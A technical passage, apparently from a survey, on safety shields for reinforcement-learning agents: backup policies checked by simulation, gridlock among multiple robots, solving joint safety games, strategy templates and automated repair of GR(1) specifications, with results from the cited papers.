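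The aircraft rarely need to carry out the manoeuvre. The software looks for the safe command closest to the autopilot's, and uses the manoeuvre only to ensure that a safe command exists. Squires and colleagues also let each aircraft calculate its own command without receiving the others' commands. This version may correct the autopilot more than necessary, and each aircraft still has to sense the position and heading of all the others. *Safety With Limited Range Sensing Constraints For Fixed Wing Aircraft* (2020) points out that a sensor with too short a range may detect another aircraft too late to turn.

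### Checking the fallback by simulation

Designers can avoid computing $K$ for the whole state space by testing only the states the agent is about to enter. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, combines a learned policy with a backup policy in this way. The designers supply a set of invariant states, where the backup policy is known to be safe forever. For a walking robot, these might be states in which it stands upright at rest. At each step, the software does the following:

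1. It simulates one step of the learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated run reaches an invariant state without first entering an unsafe one, the software executes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy passes this test starting from that state. The proof of safety is the same as for $K$, provided the robot starts in an invariant state.

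The run has to end in an invariant state, because a run that is safe for $N$ steps may still lead to a crash on the next step. A car that can no longer avoid a wall five steps away would pass a check that covers only three steps. Brorholt and colleagues raise this objection to the shields of Xiao and colleagues, which check a fixed number of steps ahead.

The backup policy must also be able to bring the robot to the invariant states. If it can only keep a resting robot at rest, any movement leaves the recoverable set, so the robot never moves. Adding braking solves this. For example, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so it may drive at that speed wherever it has more than 4 metres of clear floor ahead.

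Designers can train the braking policy by reinforcement learning without verifying it in advance, because the simulation tests it before each use. A bad policy only causes more interventions. Running out of computing time also only causes more interventions, because the software can treat an unfinished check as a failure and use the backup policy.

Simulation works particularly well when there are several properties to enforce. In a joint game, each property's memory multiplies the number of states, but a simulated run only updates each memory once per step. However, the backup policy must satisfy all the properties from every invariant state.

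Bastani assumes that the software can locate obstacles accurately and has an exact model in which each action has a single outcome. If wind can push a drone in three ways at each step, a ten-step check may have to cover $3^{10}$, or 59,049, runs. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. Goodall writes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) that this extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee.

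Another extension samples runs from a known random model, but Goodall notes that it scales poorly when designers want a high level of safety. For each decision, the software would need about 30,000 sampled runs without a failure to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

### When one robot's braking endangers another

With several robots, the simplest approach is to treat them as one system and switch all of them to the backup policy whenever one is in danger. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) switches only as many as necessary. In the paper's example, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot on its right will run into it, so that robot has to brake too, but the third can continue.

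The algorithm starts with every robot on its learned policy and simulates the next step, followed by all robots braking. It switches any robots that fail this check to the backup policy and tests again, since each switch may endanger others. If the check still fails but there are no further robots to switch, all robots use the backup policy. This is always safe because the previous step's check established that all robots could brake together from the current state.

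This greedy search may switch more robots than necessary, but it avoids testing every combination (1,024 for ten robots). It needs a central computer with an exact model of all the robots and access to their policies.

Zhang and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes for each setting. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policy alone kept robots safe less than half the time. Both the greedy method and the simple approach prevented all collisions, but in many settings robots reached their goals about ten times as often with the greedy method. With three robots, the greedy method reached goals nearly as often as the learned policy alone, but with four it fell well behind, probably because the robots braked for each other more often.

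### How repeated stopping leads to gridlock

A fallback that stops the agent can leave it in the same situation at every step. Suppose a robot with a fixed, non-random policy stops in front of an obstacle. The policy proposes driving forward, the software rejects this, and the robot stays where it is. Nothing has changed, so the policy proposes the same action again. The robot never moves, even though steering around the obstacle might be safe.

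Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by using the backup policy to test states and, only when necessary, to choose actions. When the learned action fails the check, a planner searches for a short sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states. It tries to maximize the reward earned during the sequence plus the learned policy's estimate of the reward afterward. If the planner finds no such sequence, the software still uses the backup policy.

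On 13 benchmarks, this method needed 76% fewer interventions than ordinary model-predictive shielding and earned 29% more reward after training. Banerjee and colleagues measure the reward lost by using a fallback instead of the best action, and prove that their bound on this loss shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. However, computing time also grows exponentially, and the method still assumes a deterministic model.

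Better planning by one agent is not enough when separate shields cause the gridlock. For example, suppose four agents fill a closed two-by-two room where each cell belongs to a different factored shield, and each agent tries to move one cell clockwise. A central shield would let them all move at once. The factored shields reject every "join" request because each cell is occupied and its occupant's "leave" request might fail, so all four agents stay in place forever.

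Xiao and colleagues merge the shields of nearby agents and split them again when the agents move apart. A merged shield for the room could allow the rotation, because it would check all four moves together. On grid maps with four agents, this method needed fewer steps than factored shields, and neither method allowed collisions. But if all the agents gather in one place, the merged shield covers all of them and becomes as hard to compute as a central one.

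Designers can instead detect gridlock while the robots are running. The system in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) checks for neighbouring robots that have all slowed down without getting closer to their goals, and for a robot that has not reached its next waypoint within a set time. A planner then coordinates the nearby robots on a small part of the map. Robots that are only waiting briefly can also show these signs, so the time limits determine how often the planner intervenes unnecessarily.

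### Fallbacks when the model is uncertain

Goodall's own shield learns a Gaussian process model of the system's motion from experience. The model predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, which the shield uses to calculate a range of possible future states without sampling. The shield accepts the learned action if, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_t$, the backup policy can then bring the system safely into the invariant set within $N$ steps.

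If the system starts in the invariant set and the allowed risks over $T$ steps add up to $\epsilon$, the probability of any violation during those steps is at most $\epsilon$. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, the software could allow a risk of 0.001% at each step. This guarantee holds if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

The method requires designers to supply a backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller, whatever the disturbances. They therefore need reliable knowledge of how the system behaves near its resting point, but not the full equations of motion.

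*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops this requirement by training the backup policy as well. The backup policy learns to minimize the probability of ever violating the safety property, while a separate policy learns the task. The software accepts a task action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is small enough. As the backup policy improves, the software can accept more actions, up to the largest set possible with any backup policy.

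Their method has three modes for finite environments:

| Mode | Knowledge of the model | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Designers supply all transition probabilities | From the first training step |
| Model-based | Software estimates the probabilities by counting transitions | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Software estimates the risk of each action directly | As training converges |

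All three assume that the danger of an action becomes apparent within a limited number of steps. For example, a car that has passed its last chance to brake soon hits the obstacle. The starting states must also be safe enough under the backup policy. To handle several properties, the state must include the memory needed to track each one, so the tables grow as they do in a joint game.

For an unlimited run, the allowed risks must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

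$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

After 1,000 steps, this allows less than a millionth of the total risk per step, so the software becomes more cautious the longer it runs.

In tests on small environments, the model-based and model-free modes reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger environments. The theoretical guarantee needs far more data. In the model-based mode, the required number of visits to each state and action grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead and $\epsilon'$ is the allowed error. For ten steps and an error of 0.001, this factor alone is 100 million. These visits must include dangerous actions, so the agent can violate the safety property many times before the guarantee applies.

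## Solving the joint game again

A fallback protects the agent only in the states where it works, which may be a small part of the joint winning region $J$. To use all of $J$, designers must solve one safety game for all the properties together. The solution is the joint shield, which allows an action in a state of $J$ if every possible successor also lies in $J$.

The joint shield is the most permissive shield that enforces all the properties, for the same reason that each property has a unique most permissive shield. It allows at least one action in every state of $J$, so an agent that starts in $J$ never gets stuck. The agent also never enters a doomed state, because those states lie outside $J$. Inside $J$, the joint shield differs from a plain intersection of maximally permissive shields only by forbidding actions that could lead to a doomed state.

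Solving the joint game also removes spurious conflicts, as long as the algorithm considers every action and not just the ones the shields stored. If each shield stores only one turn at the fork with an exit into the yard, an algorithm that starts from those stored turns finds no common action and removes the fork. It finds the exit if it instead tests every action against both winning regions.

### The size of the joint game

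The number of combined states is at most the product of the components' state counts. The algorithm can reuse the separate solutions by starting from the intersection of their winning regions.

Suppose five components with 100 states each depend on the same agent's actions. The five separate games have 500 states in all, while the combined game has $100^5$, or ten billion. If the winning region of each separate game contains 60 states, only $60^5$ combinations remain, which is about 778 million, or less than 8% of the total.

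If each state has 15 transitions and a program processes ten million transitions a second, one pass over the remaining combinations takes about 20 minutes instead of more than four hours. With a sixth component of the same kind, the 20-minute pass would take about 19 hours.

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesize a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, although every shield they did synthesize took less than two minutes. The limit is this abrupt because each added agent multiplies the work. On a map with 50 free cells, a third agent multiplies the number of states by 50 and the number of joint actions by five, so two minutes of work could become more than eight hours. A newer tool or computer may handle more agents, but it would not remove this growth. Brorholt and colleagues ran into the same problem with three cars in 2024.

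A coarser model can make the joint game much smaller. For two agents in a corridor of six cells, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues track only the distance between them, which reduces 36 pairs of positions to 11 values. Such a model must still account for walls, because an agent that pushes against a wall stays where it is, and an agent following close behind could run into it.

### Recomputing part of the game

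Designers can often avoid solving the whole game. The environment can steer an agent from any doomed state to a blocking one, so a state that cannot lead to a blocking state is not doomed. The algorithm can therefore start at the blocking states and work backwards. It removes each one, deletes every action that could lead to it, and then removes any state left without actions.

Suppose a warehouse has fifty halls and only one leads to a fork. The algorithm removes the fork and the ramp, deletes "enter ramp" in that hall, and stops because the cart can still wait there. It leaves the other forty-nine halls unchanged. If the separate shields are maximally permissive, the result is exactly the joint shield, with its full guarantee. Finding the blocking states takes most of the computation, but designers can limit this step to reachable states by searching forwards from the start.

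Another option is to merge only the shields that conflict. If each component has 100 states, the joint game for two of them has 10,000 states, and the other three shields stay unchanged. But the merged shield may be stricter than the two it replaces, so it can conflict with a shield that had no conflicts before.

Merging the two bay shields leaves the cart with only "wait" in the hall. A third shield that forbids waiting there for more than a minute would then conflict with the merged shield, even though all three shields allowed the cart to enter the ramp before the merge. Designers therefore have to check for blocking states again after each merge. Once none remain, the combination has the full guarantee, but in the worst case the last merge requires solving the complete joint game.

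Software can also solve a smaller game while the agents are running. To recompute merged shields for nearby agents quickly, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan's *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* adds a step counter $t$ to each state and requires the agents to stay safe only while $t \le k$.

They state without proof that every action is then safe at every time step, but looking a fixed number of steps ahead does not guarantee this in general. For the cart, a two-move look-ahead covers entering the ramp and driving to the fork, but a property is violated only on the third move. Their collision-free tests do not prove the claim, because an agent on a grid can always stay in its cell, so a short look-ahead may have been enough there.

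Looking $k$ moves ahead gives the full guarantee if the joint computation removes its last state within $k-1$ rounds. Designers usually learn how many rounds it takes only by solving the joint game. They can instead require every look-ahead to end in a state where a fallback is sound, as in model-predictive shielding. This is safe for any $k$, but it may forbid more than the joint shield does.

### Combining rules with strategy templates

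Designers who add properties one at a time would have to solve a new joint game after each addition. Strategy templates avoid many of these games by turning the solution for each property into rules about the controller's moves. In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, the controller and the environment take turns. The controller must never make an unsafe move and may make a co-live move only finitely often. If the play keeps returning to a state where a live group has a move, the controller must keep making moves from that group.

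One example in the paper has six positions, $a$ to $f$. To always avoid $f$, the controller must never move from $d$ to $e$, so that move is unsafe. To visit $c$ or $d$ again and again, it must keep using the live group that contains the moves from $a$ to $c$ and from $a$ to $d$. To visit $b$ only finitely often, it must eventually stop making the moves from $a$ to $b$, $d$ to $b$ and $d$ to $e$. The controller can follow all these rules at once.

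To combine templates, the algorithm collects all their rules and intersects their winning regions. It then checks for conflicts. Let $S$ be the set of unsafe moves and $D$ the set of co-live moves. Write $E(v)$ for all the moves from state $v$, and $H(v)$ for those that belong to a live group $H$. The template is conflict-free if, for every state $v$ where the controller moves and every live group with a move from $v$,

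$$E(v) \not\subseteq S \cup D \quad \text{and} \quad H(v) \not\subseteq S \cup D.$$

The first condition ensures that the controller has a move it can repeat forever. The second ensures that every live group contains such a move. If both hold, the controller can delete the unsafe and co-live moves and take the remaining ones in turn. This strategy satisfies every property, and the algorithm can construct it in time linear in the number of moves.

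If the check fails at some states, the algorithm requires the play to visit them only finitely often. It then solves each property again within the intersection of the winning regions and repeats the check. Because it still solves one property at a time, the exponent in its worst-case running time depends on the most complex property. The exponent for a complete algorithm depends on the sum over all properties.

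Templates for safety properties contain no co-live moves or live groups. When all the properties are safety properties, the only possible conflict is therefore a blocking state, where every move is unsafe for at least one property. This conflict is never spurious, because safety templates allow the same moves as maximally permissive shields.

With liveness, one property may require a move to be taken infinitely often while another allows it only finitely often. Such clashes can be spurious, because a liveness template may leave out some winning strategies.

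### When the check finds a false conflict

In the same game with six positions, suppose one property allows only finitely many visits to $b$, and a second property holds if the play visits $b$ infinitely often or eventually stays at $a$ forever. The controller can satisfy both by staying at $a$.

The template for the second property leaves out this possibility. It puts the moves from $a$ to $b$, $d$ to $b$ and $d$ to $e$ into a live group, while the first template marks the same three moves as co-live. The algorithm finds conflicts at $a$ and $d$ and requires the play to leave both permanently, which rules out the only joint solution. The algorithm therefore returns an empty winning region, although the true region contains every position.

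This failure did not occur in the paper's tests. On 200 games from one set of benchmarks and more than 1,400 from another, the prototype found the complete winning region whenever it finished. At most two games in any test exceeded the ten-second time limit. When properties arrived one at a time, the prototype took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for a complete solver. When all the properties were available from the start, the complete solver was faster on average.

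The same check helps when an actuator fails. The software marks the failed moves as unsafe and looks for conflicts. If there are none, the controller can continue without a new computation. If there is a conflict, the software solves the game again without the failed moves, which always finds a winning strategy if one exists. In tests on more than 200 games, most had no conflict even after 30% of the moves failed.

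In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues use templates to shield a robot whose policy is already fixed. A user can add walls or target cells while the robot moves, and the software updates the shield. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly the shield shifts the policy's probabilities towards moves in live groups. A small $\gamma$ keeps the reward close to the original policy's, and a larger one makes the robot visit its targets more often. Such a shield can therefore counter gridlock, which a pure safety shield cannot do.

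### Energy limits and simultaneous moves

*Quantitative Strategy Templates*, by Anand and colleagues, labels moves with the battery charge they need. A conflict arises if the other properties rule out all the moves with the lowest charge in some state. The algorithm then deletes those moves and solves the energy game again. It can start from the previous values because deleting moves can only raise the charges needed elsewhere. In tests that added five objectives one at a time, this was about 10,000 times faster than solving from scratch on the most complex games, but it could be slower on simple ones.

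The algorithm missed part of the winning region more often than the 2023 version. Each of 245 games combined an energy-type objective with a set of states that the play could visit only finitely often:

| States in the restricted set | Games with an incomplete result |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 75% | 28 |

That is about 9% of the 735 cases, and the failure rate rose with the number of rounds needed to resolve conflicts. Some failures occur because the algorithm deletes a conflicting move altogether, although a correct strategy might use it a few times and then stop.

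Anand and colleagues also point out that several energy objectives may have no joint solution even if their winning regions are identical. Suppose a robot has two batteries. At each step, it can charge one of them by one unit while the other loses two. It can keep either battery alone charged forever, but the total charge falls by one unit per step, so no initial charge is enough to sustain both.

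*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that move at the same time. A robot that must enter an area alone may then have to choose its direction at random, because another robot could counter any fixed choice. The rules become conditions on probabilities. For a co-live action, the probabilities of taking it on each visit to a state must have a finite sum. The robot may take such an action with probability 1/2 on the first visit, 1/4 on the second, and so on, but not with probability 1% on every visit.

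Anand and colleagues prove that if the combined template is conflict-free, the controller can satisfy all the objectives from every state in the intersection of the winning regions. The check can therefore show, without solving a joint game, that no state is doomed. To measure how often the check fails, they added random objectives to four games with 26 to 55 states. Adding one objective that required repeated visits to certain states caused conflicts in at most 36% of samples. Conflicts were more common with more objectives, or with objectives that allowed only finitely many visits to some states.

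These figures are rates of conflict, whereas the 2023 and 2025 figures count incomplete results after the algorithm had tried to resolve the conflicts. Many of the tests also used random objectives. Safety requirements for one machine often restrict the same few actions, so they may clash more often than random objectives do.

### Changing the specification

If the joint computation removes the starting state, designers have to change the specification. For the cart that must not wait in the hall for more than a minute, they could build another exit at the fork, drop the time limit, or arrange for staff to collect the cart within a minute and add that assumption to the model.

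Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, automate some of these changes. GR(1) is a class of specifications with the form

$$\text{assumptions about the environment} \;\rightarrow\; \text{guarantees by the system}.$$

Each side of a GR(1) specification, the assumptions and the guarantees, can contain starting conditions, rules for single steps, and conditions that must hold again and again. A program can solve a GR(1) game in time polynomial in the number of states. For general temporal logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

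Their main example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee requires the pump to run at the next step if the water is high. Another requires it to be off at the next step if there is methane, which the pump could ignite. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one guarantee allows only "on" and the other only "off", so the state is blocking. The software then repairs the specification:

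1. A monitor detects that the environment has violated an assumption, and the software pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions so that they permit what happened. Here it can simply drop the assumption about methane and high water.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment can break a guarantee. The learning program weakens the guarantees until that strategy no longer breaks any, and the tool checks again.

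For the mine, the repaired guarantee requires pumping when the water is high, unless there is methane. The software could also have resolved the conflict by allowing the pump to run in methane. Georgescu and colleagues choose the first repair because they judge an explosion more dangerous, so someone still has to rank the two properties. Pausing the agent is also a fallback, but it may be unsafe for a moving vehicle.

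Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification permits the observed events and that some controller can satisfy it. They conclude that the agent's current state always lies in the new winning region. That does not follow, because the agent may have reached a state outside that region while relying on the old assumption.

Their second experiment, based on the Atari game Seaquest, shows the problem. A submarine at the maximum depth of 92 rises four units per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface. Under the original assumption, it uses one unit of oxygen per step and needs 23 units. The test later doubles this rate, so the submarine needs 46. The doubling starts when 48 units remain, so the submarine can still surface. If it started at 40 units, the old shield could already have let the submarine go too deep to surface. The software should therefore check the current state against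 the new winning region before it lets the agent continue.

A specification can also fail before the agent starts. Suppose the mine's designers add that high water must always eventually clear. The environment could make this impossible by keeping methane present forever, which would prevent the pump from running. Georgescu and colleagues fix this by assuming that methane will always eventually be absent for two consecutive steps, long enough to pump the water down. No finite observation can prove this assumption false, so the monitor can only warn that no such interval has occurred for a long time. The shield keeps it possible to clear the water but never forces the agent to use the interval.

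### Tests of specification repair

In the mine experiment, methane and high water never occurred together during training but could do so during testing. Rewards were negative because they measured costs, mostly for electricity and high water. Success means that a run satisfied the repaired guarantees:

| Controller | Reward in testing | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
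| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, repaired shield | −765 | 100% |

The fixed shield let any action through when the guarantees conflicted, so it gave no protection in the states where it was needed. Repairing the shield restored compliance and reduced reward only slightly. The fixed controller for the repaired specification was as safe as the repaired shield but much more expensive to run, because it could not choose when to pump, for example when electricity was cheap.

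These results do not show whether repairing a specification during operation works as well as starting with the right one, because no learning agent in the mine had a shield with the repaired specification during training. The Seaquest experiment includes that comparison. An agent trained with the repaired shield scored 75.6 on average, and one whose shield changed during the test scored 58.8. The difference may be due to chance, since each agent had only five training runs and the standard errors were 13.9 and 20.4. Neither agent ran out of oxygen, whereas agents with shields based on the original oxygen model did so in almost every episode.

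The Seaquest repair also removed two goals that required the submarine to keep rescuing divers at certain depths. The software records each change in a readable log, so an operator can see which goals the agent no longer has to meet. For large specifications, the repeated learning and synthesis may take too long to run during operation. The method also needs a finite set of discrete states.
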